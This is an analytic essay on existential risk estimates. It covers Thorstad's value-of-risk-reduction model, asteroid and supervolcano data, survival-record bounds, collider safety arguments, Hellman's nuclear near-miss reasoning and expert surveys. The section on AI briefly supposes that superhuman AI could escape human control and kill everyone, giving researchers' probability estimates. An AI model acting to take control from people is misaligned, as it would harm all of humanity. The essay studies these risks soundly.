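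In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so this century contributes v(1 − r) to the expected value of the future, the next contributes v(1 − r)^2, and so on. These contributions add up to v(1 − r)/r, the average number of centuries humanity survives multiplied by the value of each. If the risk is one in six per century, the expected value of the future is 5v, the value of five centuries of human existence.

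Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of all later centuries, v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. Multiplying the extra chance of survival by the value of surviving gives an expected gain of fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

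With r at one in six and f at 10 percent, the risk falls from 16.7 to 15 percent, so the chance of survival rises by one in sixty. Survival is worth 6v, so the gain is 0.1v. If the risk were one in sixty, the same 10 percent cut would raise the chance of survival by one in 600, but survival would be worth 60v, and the gain would again be 0.1v. When the risk is higher, a 10 percent cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is shorter on average.

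Thorstad then assumed that each century is worth more than the last, since later ones might contain more people living better lives. If this century is worth v, the next 2v, the third 3v, and so on, then surviving this century is worth v/r^2 instead of v/r. The gain becomes fr × v/r^2 = fv/r, which falls as r rises.

| Risk per century | Extra chance of survival from a 10% cut | Gain if every century is worth v | Gain if value grows linearly |
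|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 60 | 0.1v | 0.6v |
| 1 in 60 | 1 in 600 | 0.1v | 6v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1v | 1,000v |

Measuring the cut in percentage points doesn't strengthen the pessimist's case. With constant values, removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.06v when the risk is one in six per century and 0.6v when it is one in sixty. A point is presumably easier to remove when the risk is higher, but it would have to be ten times easier for the same effort to be worth as much.

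This is a problem for anyone who argues that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because the total risk is high. In the Simple Model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. Cutting it by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, which for eight billion people is less than one year of one person's life. Thorstad concluded that many people in this debate may have been supporting their opponents' case, since advocates of prevention publicise frightening totals and sceptics try to lower them.

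Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent could cost as little as 12.5 cents per year of life saved. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost with a total risk of 20 percent in every century and a programme that lowers the risk only in this one, and got $250 per year of life saved. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. With Ord's own estimates of one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in six overall, the same formula gives $125.

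Prevention still has value. A gain of 0.1v equals ten years of life for all of humanity. If the catastrophe were extinction, cutting the risk from 16.7 to 15 percent would save, on average, more than 130 million of the eight billion people now alive. That benefit grows with the risk, so a high total risk is still a good argument for someone who cares mainly about the present population, although the appeal to the far future loses force.

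### Which assumptions would restore the argument

Faster growth somewhat raises the value of reducing risk. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, the 10 percent cut is worth 6.6v at a risk of one in six. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 109v. Thorstad doubts that such an expansion would begin soon enough to matter, and notes that demographers expect the population to shrink. Growth also adds more to the value of the cut for an optimist about risk. If value grows with the square, the same cut is worth about 700v at a risk of one in sixty.

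Critics can also object that the model allows people to lower the risk only in their own century, although a treaty or a new defence might keep working long afterwards. Thorstad considered this too. Eliminating the risk for the next N centuries is worth Nv, so a treaty that did this for 300 years would be worth 3v. Permanently cutting the risk by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is one in six per century, a permanent 10 percent cut is worth 0.67v and a permanent 90 percent cut 54v, but permanently lowering the risk to 1 in 10,000 is worth almost 10,000v. A permanent cut can therefore restore the argument if it removes nearly all of the risk. Thorstad found it hard to believe that institutions founded today would still be keeping the risk low millions of years from now.

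The time of perils asks less of any single action. If the risk is going to fall anyway, people today only have to help humanity reach the safe period. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently. Almost all the gain from cutting this century's risk then equals fr × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × the value of the safe future. In words, this is the extra chance of surviving now, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of what lies beyond them. Adding a small term for the dangerous centuries themselves, which is never more than fv, gives these values for a 10 percent cut when the present risk is one in six:

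| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.15v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14v | 8v | 3.3v | 0.6v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 139v | 80v | 32v | 5.3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad illustrates why it matters that the danger is short by imagining a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If this lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life is likely to follow, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

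If the danger lasts fewer than six centuries, raising the estimate slightly above one in six makes reducing the risk more valuable, as a higher estimate usually does. The extra catastrophes prevented outweigh the lower chance of reaching safety later.

Uncertainty about the risk changes the survival figures a great deal but does not have this effect. Suppose the risk is constant but equally likely to be one in three or 1 in 10,000, which averages about one in six. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 51 percent instead of 16, and humanity survives about 5,000 further centuries on average instead of five. Yet in the Simple Model a 10 percent cut is still worth only 0.1v, because that is its value in either case. The cut removes much risk only in the case where the future is likely to be short anyway. The argument works only if the risk is high now and low later in the same possible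 future.

### Whether the risk will fall

Thorstad examined three reasons to expect such a fall. The first is growing wisdom. Ord, following Sagan, sees humanity as powerful but immature and hopes it will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replied that neither explains how this would lower the risk so far or so soon. He took unity as an example. A government acting for everyone would have twenty times as many people to protect as one governing 5 percent of the world's population, and only about six times as many as India's or China's. Even if that made the world twenty times safer, the risk would fall only to 1 in 120.

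Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a society that uses its resources well will move workers and research into safety. He proved that, under certain conditions, the risk then falls fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad ranks this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he points out that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas the largest dangers in Ord's table come from new technology. Societies may also spend too little on safety, since each country would prefer the others to pay. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to send them towards it.

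Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural dangers contribute almost nothing to Ord's total. Thorstad suspects that a hostile AI or an engineered pathogen capable of killing everyone on Earth could also reach Mars. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but he doesn't expect humanity to have it for many millennia.

He left out a fourth possibility, that advanced AI will end the danger. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that a safely aligned AI might detect and stop threats far better than human police can. He thought this too plausible to dismiss, though he did not call it the most likely outcome. The possibility matters because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total, and humanity may have to get through the arrival of superhuman AI only once. Ord's other estimates would still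 leave a risk of nearly 9 percent per century, so AI would have to suppress those dangers too. *Charting the precipice* lists that as one premise of this version of the hypothesis, along with a high risk now and a future worth having, and concludes that giving the combination a low probability seems reasonable.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". Chappell objected, in a passage that Thorstad (2025) quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Their size depends partly on how far the risk eventually falls. If there is a 1 percent chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 1 in 10,000, the value of the 10 percent cut rises from 0.1v to about 1.5v. If the risk would instead drop to 1 in 10 million, the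 value rises to about 1,400v.

Thorstad answered that the versions that would yield huge value combine several strong claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and it will stay down for perhaps a million years. People can imagine countless other futures just as specific, and the probabilities of incompatible futures cannot add up to more than one, so most of them must be tiny. Anyone who gives this future a 1 percent probability therefore needs to argue for it. Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that Thorstad's paper had set the hypothesis aside just because the arguments for it were "inconclusive".

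Chappell's logic is right, but the 1 percent needs support, as Thorstad says. The time of perils hypothesis does have some support. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate already grants that the risk is high now, and at a constant one in six per century, humanity would have only about one chance in 9,000 of lasting fifty centuries. If people are still here then, the risk has very probably fallen. The weakest part of the hypothesis is the claim that the fall will be both very deep and permanent, and the largest benefits depend on that claim.

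Preventing a catastrophe today may also fail to bring safety any closer. In a 2025 forum discussion, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David Thorstad*, one contributor argued that reducing the near-term risk of extinction mostly postpones it slightly, and that the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 is to delay it until 2026. The table above assumes that each century survived brings humanity one century nearer to safety. If the same danger returns in the next century, the gain is closer to 0.1v than to 139v.

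## Evidence from the past: natural disasters and nuclear near misses

The calculations so far have assumed Ord's estimates. The evidence for those estimates is strongest for natural dangers, because asteroids and volcanoes leave craters and ash, and because humans have lived with these dangers for a very long time. The evidence is much weaker for nuclear war, where the record consists of crises that ended before escalating that far.

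### Counting asteroids

To estimate the risk from asteroids, astronomers need to know how many there are of each size and how often one hits the Earth. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) calculated an impact rate for objects more than 140 metres across by simulating five million objects with realistic orbits for 150 years each. Three hit the Earth, a rate of four hits a year for every billion objects. They put the real population at about 22,800, so an object of this size should strike about once every 11,000 years. With two simulated hits instead of three, the estimate would have been once every 17,000 years, and with four it would have been once every 8,000. The earlier estimates they collected range from once in 2,000 years to once in 100,000.

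Most of these objects would devastate a region at worst. A global catastrophe probably takes one at least a kilometre across, and Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) estimated in *NEOMOD 3* that there are about 830 of those, give or take 60. Telescopes miss some objects, especially dark ones, so the researchers simulated which ones a large sky survey would have detected and used the result to correct the survey's actual count. The number of known objects also changes as measurements improve, and revised brightness measurements removed 49 objects from roughly this size class within five months.

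*From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) reports that more than 95 percent of these large asteroids have been found, while *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) gives 88 percent. The difference matters because no known object has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from asteroids not yet found. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists an average of one impact of this size every 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. The chance of an unforeseen impact this century is therefore about 1 in 100,000 if 5 percent of the asteroids have not been found, and about 1 in 42,000 if 12 percent have not.

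The asteroids most likely to end humanity's prospects are around ten kilometres across, like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers know of four near the Earth and believe they have found them all. The chance of one hitting the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million, but tracking the four has cut the chance for the next century to at most 1 in 150 million. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets together is 1 in a million, so most of that risk must come from something other than these asteroids, most likely comets. The largest comets hit the Earth about as often as the largest asteroids, but they are much harder to detect in time because they come from the outer solar system.

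Estimating what would happen once an asteroid is heading for Earth requires judgement. NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into an asteroid about 150 metres across and changed its speed by 2.6 millimetres a second. An asteroid ten kilometres across has roughly 300,000 times the mass, and Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on one that big. If such an asteroid hit Earth, dust might block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis. Nugent and colleagues note that researchers have little data for checking models of these global effects, and rely on volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of old impacts. Beyond this evidence, Ord relied on his own judgement about survival and recovery.

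Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of Ord's natural total, and the evidence on them is worse. He puts the chance of an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres this century at 1 in 200 and the existential risk at 1 in 10,000, which implies that about one such eruption in fifty would end humanity's prospects. Even the frequency is disputed, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one published estimate of an eruption every 17,000 years and another of one every 1.1 million years. The largest eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago at Toba, in Indonesia, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. That is some reason to think the fraction is small, but nobody can derive the figure of one in fifty by counting past eruptions.

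### Two thousand centuries of survival

Humanity's survival so far puts an upper bound on the total natural risk, even without an estimate for each danger. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would have been 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 540 million. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have been 82 percent. The argument covers every natural danger our ancestors faced, including any that scientists haven't discovered yet.

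Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a constant annual risk μ, which makes the chance of surviving t years e^(−μt). They calculated the values of μ at which humanity's chance of surviving this long would be one in ten and one in a million. The table converts their annual figures to risks per century.

| Record of survival | Risk that makes survival a 1-in-10 event | Per century | Risk that makes survival a one-in-a-million event | Per century |
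|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, counting older fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 23,000 a year | 1 in 230 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 a year | 1 in 1,400 |

The figures in the table are upper limits, and the true natural risk could be anywhere below them. Ord's estimate of total natural risk, 1 in 10,000, is lower than every figure, so the record is consistent with it. But the record of our own species alone would also be consistent with a natural risk ten times as high.

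The extinction rates of other species help narrow the range. The highest mammal rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compiled is equivalent to about 1 in 5,600 per century. Species on the human branch of the family tree typically lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, which suggests a risk of very roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Modern humans are more numerous and widespread than those species were, and may have caused some of their extinctions, so our natural risk is probably lower.

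The survival record is about extinction, but Ord's definition of catastrophe also includes the permanent loss of civilisation, and for most of the 2,000 centuries there was no civilisation to lose. When Koehler raised this in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said that cities and writing have existed for only about 50 centuries, and industrial society for only a couple. The same reasoning then gives a risk per century of about 2 percent for the former and 50 percent for the latter. The record is therefore good evidence that a supervolcano is unlikely to kill everybody, but weak evidence that industrial civilisation would recover from one.

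### Only survivors can look back

A well-known objection to any argument from survival is that nobody can observe their own species' extinction, so a clean record might mean only that the observers were lucky. If thousands of planets had people on them and disasters destroyed nearly all of those planets, people on the remaining few would look back on a long, safe history and wrongly conclude that the risk was low.

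Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They assumed that a species has to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone can ask the question. They modelled the timing of that step in four ways. In the simplest model, the step has the same chance of happening every year. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the limits rise by less than a factor of two.

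A species that survived a high risk of extinction by luck would probably have a short history by the time it developed science. Suppose extinction typically comes within a thousand years and science typically takes a million. Almost every species would die out first. The rare species that did develop science would do so unusually early, after about a thousand years on average, because it would be very unlikely to last much longer than that. Humanity's 200,000-year history is therefore hard to explain if the risk was high.

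The defence fails if science cannot arrive early. If it always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that can ask the question will have survived at least that long, whatever the risk, so the length of the record is no evidence that the risk is low. Two other models have almost the same problem when their settings make an early arrival nearly impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject such settings as overconfident. Someone who believed in a high extinction rate would have to accept that humanity survived against odds of hundreds of millions to one, yet insist that an earlier arrival of science was even less likely. They also note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If the timing varied that much between human groups, it probably wasn't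 fixed for the species. This argument seems right only if the timing of early tools is evidence about how early science could arrive, which is plausible but unproven.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoided the problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. They studied cosmic events that would destroy or sterilise a planet. The other planets in the solar system are still there after 4.6 billion years, and people would be here to notice if one of them had collapsed into a black hole.

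This check does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical disaster in which empty space drops to a lower energy state. The destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late compared with most habitable planets. Using models of when such planets form, the two concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that these disasters happen less than about once in a billion years, or 1 in 10 million per century. The limit does not cover natural disasters that would kill every human but spare bacteria.

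These arguments don't apply to dangers that people have created recently, because a long record of survival limits a risk only if the risk has not risen. The two superpowers have faced each other with large nuclear arsenals since about 1955. By the formula, even an annual risk of about 3 percent, or 96 percent per century, would have left a one-in-ten chance of surviving the 71 years since then, so this record barely limits the risk. There is no record for AI systems more capable than humanity.

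The record of the past still has some use for estimating the risk from natural pandemics, which Ord groups with the human-caused risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by 870 on the tightest limit.

### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

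Some calculated risks are so small that the chance of a mistake in the calculation is much larger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, they have found the chance given that their argument is sound. The overall chance has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

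Suppose the calculated risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument behind the calculation is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the argument would be a far better explanation than an accident that unlikely.

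It is reasonable to assume that one in a thousand scientific arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and a paper can be seriously flawed and never be retracted. The flaw may lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15.

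When a calculated risk is one in a billion, allowing for a possible error will nearly always raise the estimate, because there is almost no room below it. If the estimate is moderate, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. The correction that raises a one-in-a-billion estimate would barely change an estimate of 10 percent.

Ord and colleagues accept that their argument may be flawed too. If there were only a 10 percent chance that they were right to raise the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

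Particle colliders are the best-documented case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group used this evidence to derive an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life, and judged the collider safe.

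In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) objected to how one group had interpreted its upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance of killing everyone. The real risk might well be zero, but someone relying on the limit alone has to ask whether a risk that high would be acceptable. With six billion people alive, it is equivalent to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. A second group's most cautious limit allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Both limits also depended on assumptions about how strangelets would behave, and neither group had estimated how likely those assumptions were to be true.

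The first group had also claimed it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the limit they had calculated, the Earth would probably be destroyed in that time. The second group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them, and said its theoretical arguments were convincing without the limits. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never asked the government to reconsider its approval.

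The first group's calculation had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues observe that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3 percent chance of error overall, far more than the risk the calculation was meant to bound. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom showed that the safety case had in fact neglected the survivors' bias described above. Their correction gave a reassuring new limit of one in a trillion per year, but that figure depends on their own model being correct.

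Several independent arguments justify more confidence in safety than a single argument for an extremely small probability. For the later and more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't evaporate couldn't lose their electric charge as a dangerous one would have to, and that if both claims were wrong, similar black holes would already have destroyed certain dense stars. The black holes would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed. By contrast, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below 10^−40, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

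This problem most affects the smallest estimates in Ord's table. He gives stellar explosions a one in a billion chance. If there were a one in a thousand chance that astronomers had misunderstood the danger, and the risk in that case were one in a thousand, the estimate would rise to one in a million, the same as for asteroids and comets. The total risk would barely change, but the thousandfold gap between the two estimates would disappear.

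### Nuclear war as a series of near misses

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a full-scale nuclear war, so we can't estimate its probability from past frequency. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, tries to learn more from the record by looking at how close the world has come to such a war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he compares each year since 1955 to the toss of a coin that has always landed on tails, meaning no war. We can learn little about the chance of heads from sixty-six tails in a row. But if the coin once teetered on its edge before falling, we have reason to think heads is a real possibility.

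Hellman treats international crises as partial failures of nuclear deterrence, an idea he takes from engineering. The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tyre burst on the runway, debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at between ten and a hundred times the rate of other airliners', and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. Its crash record had made it look like the safest aircraft in the world, but someone who counted these partial failures could have seen the accident coming.

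The most serious near miss was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said one in a hundred, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. All three men were in the same meetings, yet Kennedy's estimate was up to fifty times Bundy's.

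During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders did not know that the Soviet submarines their destroyers were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes. A crew member later said that one captain had ordered his torpedo armed before another officer talked him down. The Americans also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, which most of Kennedy's advisers favoured at first. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) put the chance that a similar crisis would end in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 percent.

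Hellman estimates the annual risk of nuclear war by elimination. If the risk were 10 percent a year, about six wars would have been likely in sixty years, and the chance of none would be 1 in 400. If it were 0.1 percent, the world could expect to go a thousand years without a war. There has been one crisis as severe as the Cuban Missile Crisis in 66 years, so there would be roughly fifteen in a thousand years, and Hellman doesn't believe humanity would get through all of them. That leaves 1 percent as the nearest power of ten, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

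He then restates the rate as Russian roulette. A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to one in six over roughly fifteen to eighteen years, so he says that before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the world was pulling the trigger about once every fifteen years. He estimated that it was doing so once a year for as long as the war lasted. He doesn't derive the wartime figure in a similar way, but supports it with the views of security experts. They include the former defence secretary William Perry, who thought that the use of a nuclear weapon was more likely than it had been in 1962, though he was talking about a single weapon, not a full-scale war. Four years without a nuclear war would be only weak evidence against the figure, since the chance of getting through them at one pull a year would still be 48 percent.

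The comparison with roulette also depends on the period chosen. In an earlier handout, *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman assumed an annual risk of only 1 in 500 and noted that this would accumulate to nearly 1 in 6 over the 80-year life of a child born today.

### What a near miss can show

Hellman's figure of 1 percent is higher than his main inputs suggest. If a crisis like Cuba happens once every 66 years, the annual risk of war from such crises is the chance that one of them leads to war, divided by 66.

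| Chance that such a crisis leads to war | Annual risk | Time for the risk to reach one in six |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 0.015% | 1,200 years |
| 10% (Hellman's minimum) | 0.15% | 120 years |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.5% | 36 years |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher figure) | 0.76% | 24 years |

Even Kennedy's higher figure does not give one pull of the trigger every fifteen years. Hellman can reach that rate only if lesser crises add to the risk. They probably do, but he has not worked out by how much. He lists many of them, including the standoff between Soviet and American tanks in Berlin in 1961 and a dispute at Pristina airport in 1999, when a British general refused an American order that he thought might start a third world war.

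The rate of major crises is also very uncertain, because it is estimated from a single event. By the usual statistical standard, one crisis in 66 years is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,600 years.

A more basic difficulty is that a near miss shows both that events moved some distance towards war and that something stopped them. Engineers can tell how often a burst tyre punctures a fuel tank because they have seen many burst tyres, but nobody has seen many submarine captains decide whether to fire a nuclear torpedo. Hellman suggests a probability of about 25 percent for that incident, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon. This is a guess from a sample of two, and it can't show whether the second officer was a lucky exception or the kind of safeguard that usually works.

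People also learn from crises. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate faster. Such learning would make later crises less dangerous, although new weapons and new nuclear powers may have had the opposite effect. Hellman's model assumes a constant risk, though he admits that the real risk varies enormously. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

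Given these problems, Hellman's method supports the claim that the annual risk of nuclear war has been well above that of a large asteroid impact, and probably above one in several thousand. It does not establish that the risk has been as high as 1 percent. He presents the work as a first step and calls for a larger study in which experts would estimate the frequency and severity of crises separately.

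### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

Hellman uses Russian roulette to describe the risk of nuclear war, whereas Ord uses it to describe the risk of losing humanity's whole future. Ord estimates a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war this century, which is equivalent to pulling the trigger once about every 350 years. Hellman's estimate of 1 percent a year comes to 63 percent over a century, nearly thirteen times Ord's estimate.

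Combining Hellman's rate with Ord's 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential gives an existential risk of about 1 in 80 for the century, compared with 1 in 1,000 in Ord's table. That would make nuclear war one of the larger risks, though still well below engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. With that figure, even Hellman's rate gives a risk of about 1 in 1,600 for the century. But if Kennedy's odds were right, the same figure implies that the risk of extinction in 1962 alone was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious limit on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes.

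Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that before he researched the book, he had expected to estimate a higher risk from nuclear war. The main way it could threaten everyone is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Carl Sagan thought this could cause extinction, but Ord found that the scientists now studying nuclear winter don't see how it would. He gave their view a lot of weight because they have more reason than most to stress the danger. He could not see why industrial society would collapse in New Zealand, which is an unlikely target and where people could fish. Most of his 2 percent estimate covers effects that nobody has modelled and the possibility that a future arms race will produce far larger arsenals.

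The rest depends on whether survivors could rebuild after a worldwide collapse. Civilisation arose independently at least five times, which is encouraging, but there has been only one industrial revolution. Ord said that some people put the chance that humanity would never recover at 0.1 percent and others put it at 90 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of 900, far more than Ord's and Hellman's estimates of the chance of war.

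## Evidence from experts and forecasting tournaments

AI and engineered pandemics account for most of Ord's total, but neither has a record like that of asteroids or even nuclear crises, so the evidence for these two rows is mostly informed opinion. Researchers have collected estimates through surveys, a public database and a large forecasting tournament, and these differ by far more than the factor of three in Ord's caption.

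### The two judgements in the AI row

Ord's 10 percent for AI is a 50 percent chance that AI surpasses human intelligence this century, multiplied by a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He had much better support for the first factor, which matched surveys of AI experts and of the public. In a passage that Aird copied into his database, Ord said that anyone with a wildly different number should have to justify that number. He cited no survey for the second factor, but argued that the people trying to align AI with human values find the task extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful, which makes it hard to defend a chance of success above 80 percent.

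This argument relies on a self-selected group, since people who expect alignment to be easy have less reason to work on it. Its members also disagree. Aird lists one alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, at about 5 percent for one kind of AI catastrophe, and another, Buck Shlegeris, at 50 percent. A third, Paul Christiano, thought that failures of alignment would cost about 10 percent of the future's expected value. Ord gives the same number for a slightly different quantity. Christiano added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number", and said he would give different figures if asked again. The lowest estimate, Fodor's 0.05 percent for a single route to catastrophe, is a thousandth of Shlegeris's, and Fodor told readers not to take it very seriously.

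Splitting the estimate shows how much each factor could matter. The first can at most double, while the second could rise fivefold. Someone who feels sure that AI will surpass humanity this century, but keeps Ord's 20 percent for the second factor, gets 20 percent for the AI row and about 27 percent for the total. Either factor could also fall almost to zero, but few people who follow AI would now put the first very low, so most of the disagreement must be about the second.

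That factor also depends on how suddenly AI will improve, which the table doesn't show. Shah's estimate was about 10 percent if nobody motivated by the long-term future did any further work on the problem. If AI advanced in a sudden jump, his estimate was about 70 percent, though he was much less sure of that number. Two people could agree with both estimates and still give very different overall figures because they disagree about how likely a jump is.

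### Asking a roomful of experts

Averaging many people's guesses might remove some of the error in any one of them. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an early attempt, in which participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers, meaning half the respondents gave a higher number and half a lower one. "Molecular nanotechnology" refers to hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule.

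| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
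| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| **Any cause** | | | **19%** |

The total of 19 percent is close to the one in six that Ord published twelve years later, but partly because differences between the individual estimates happen to cancel out. The agreement is therefore weaker support for Ord's figure than it looks. The participants ranked nanotechnology weapons equal first with AI, whereas Ord's table puts nanotechnology among several dangers that share 2 percent. Their figure for nuclear war is ten times his, even though they were judging extinction alone and he was judging a wider class of outcomes.

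For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that many participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everybody. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths.

Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised treating its results with caution. They excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, and excluding those would raise the medians. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely after seeing its possible causes listed separately. In addition, people who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably take them more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

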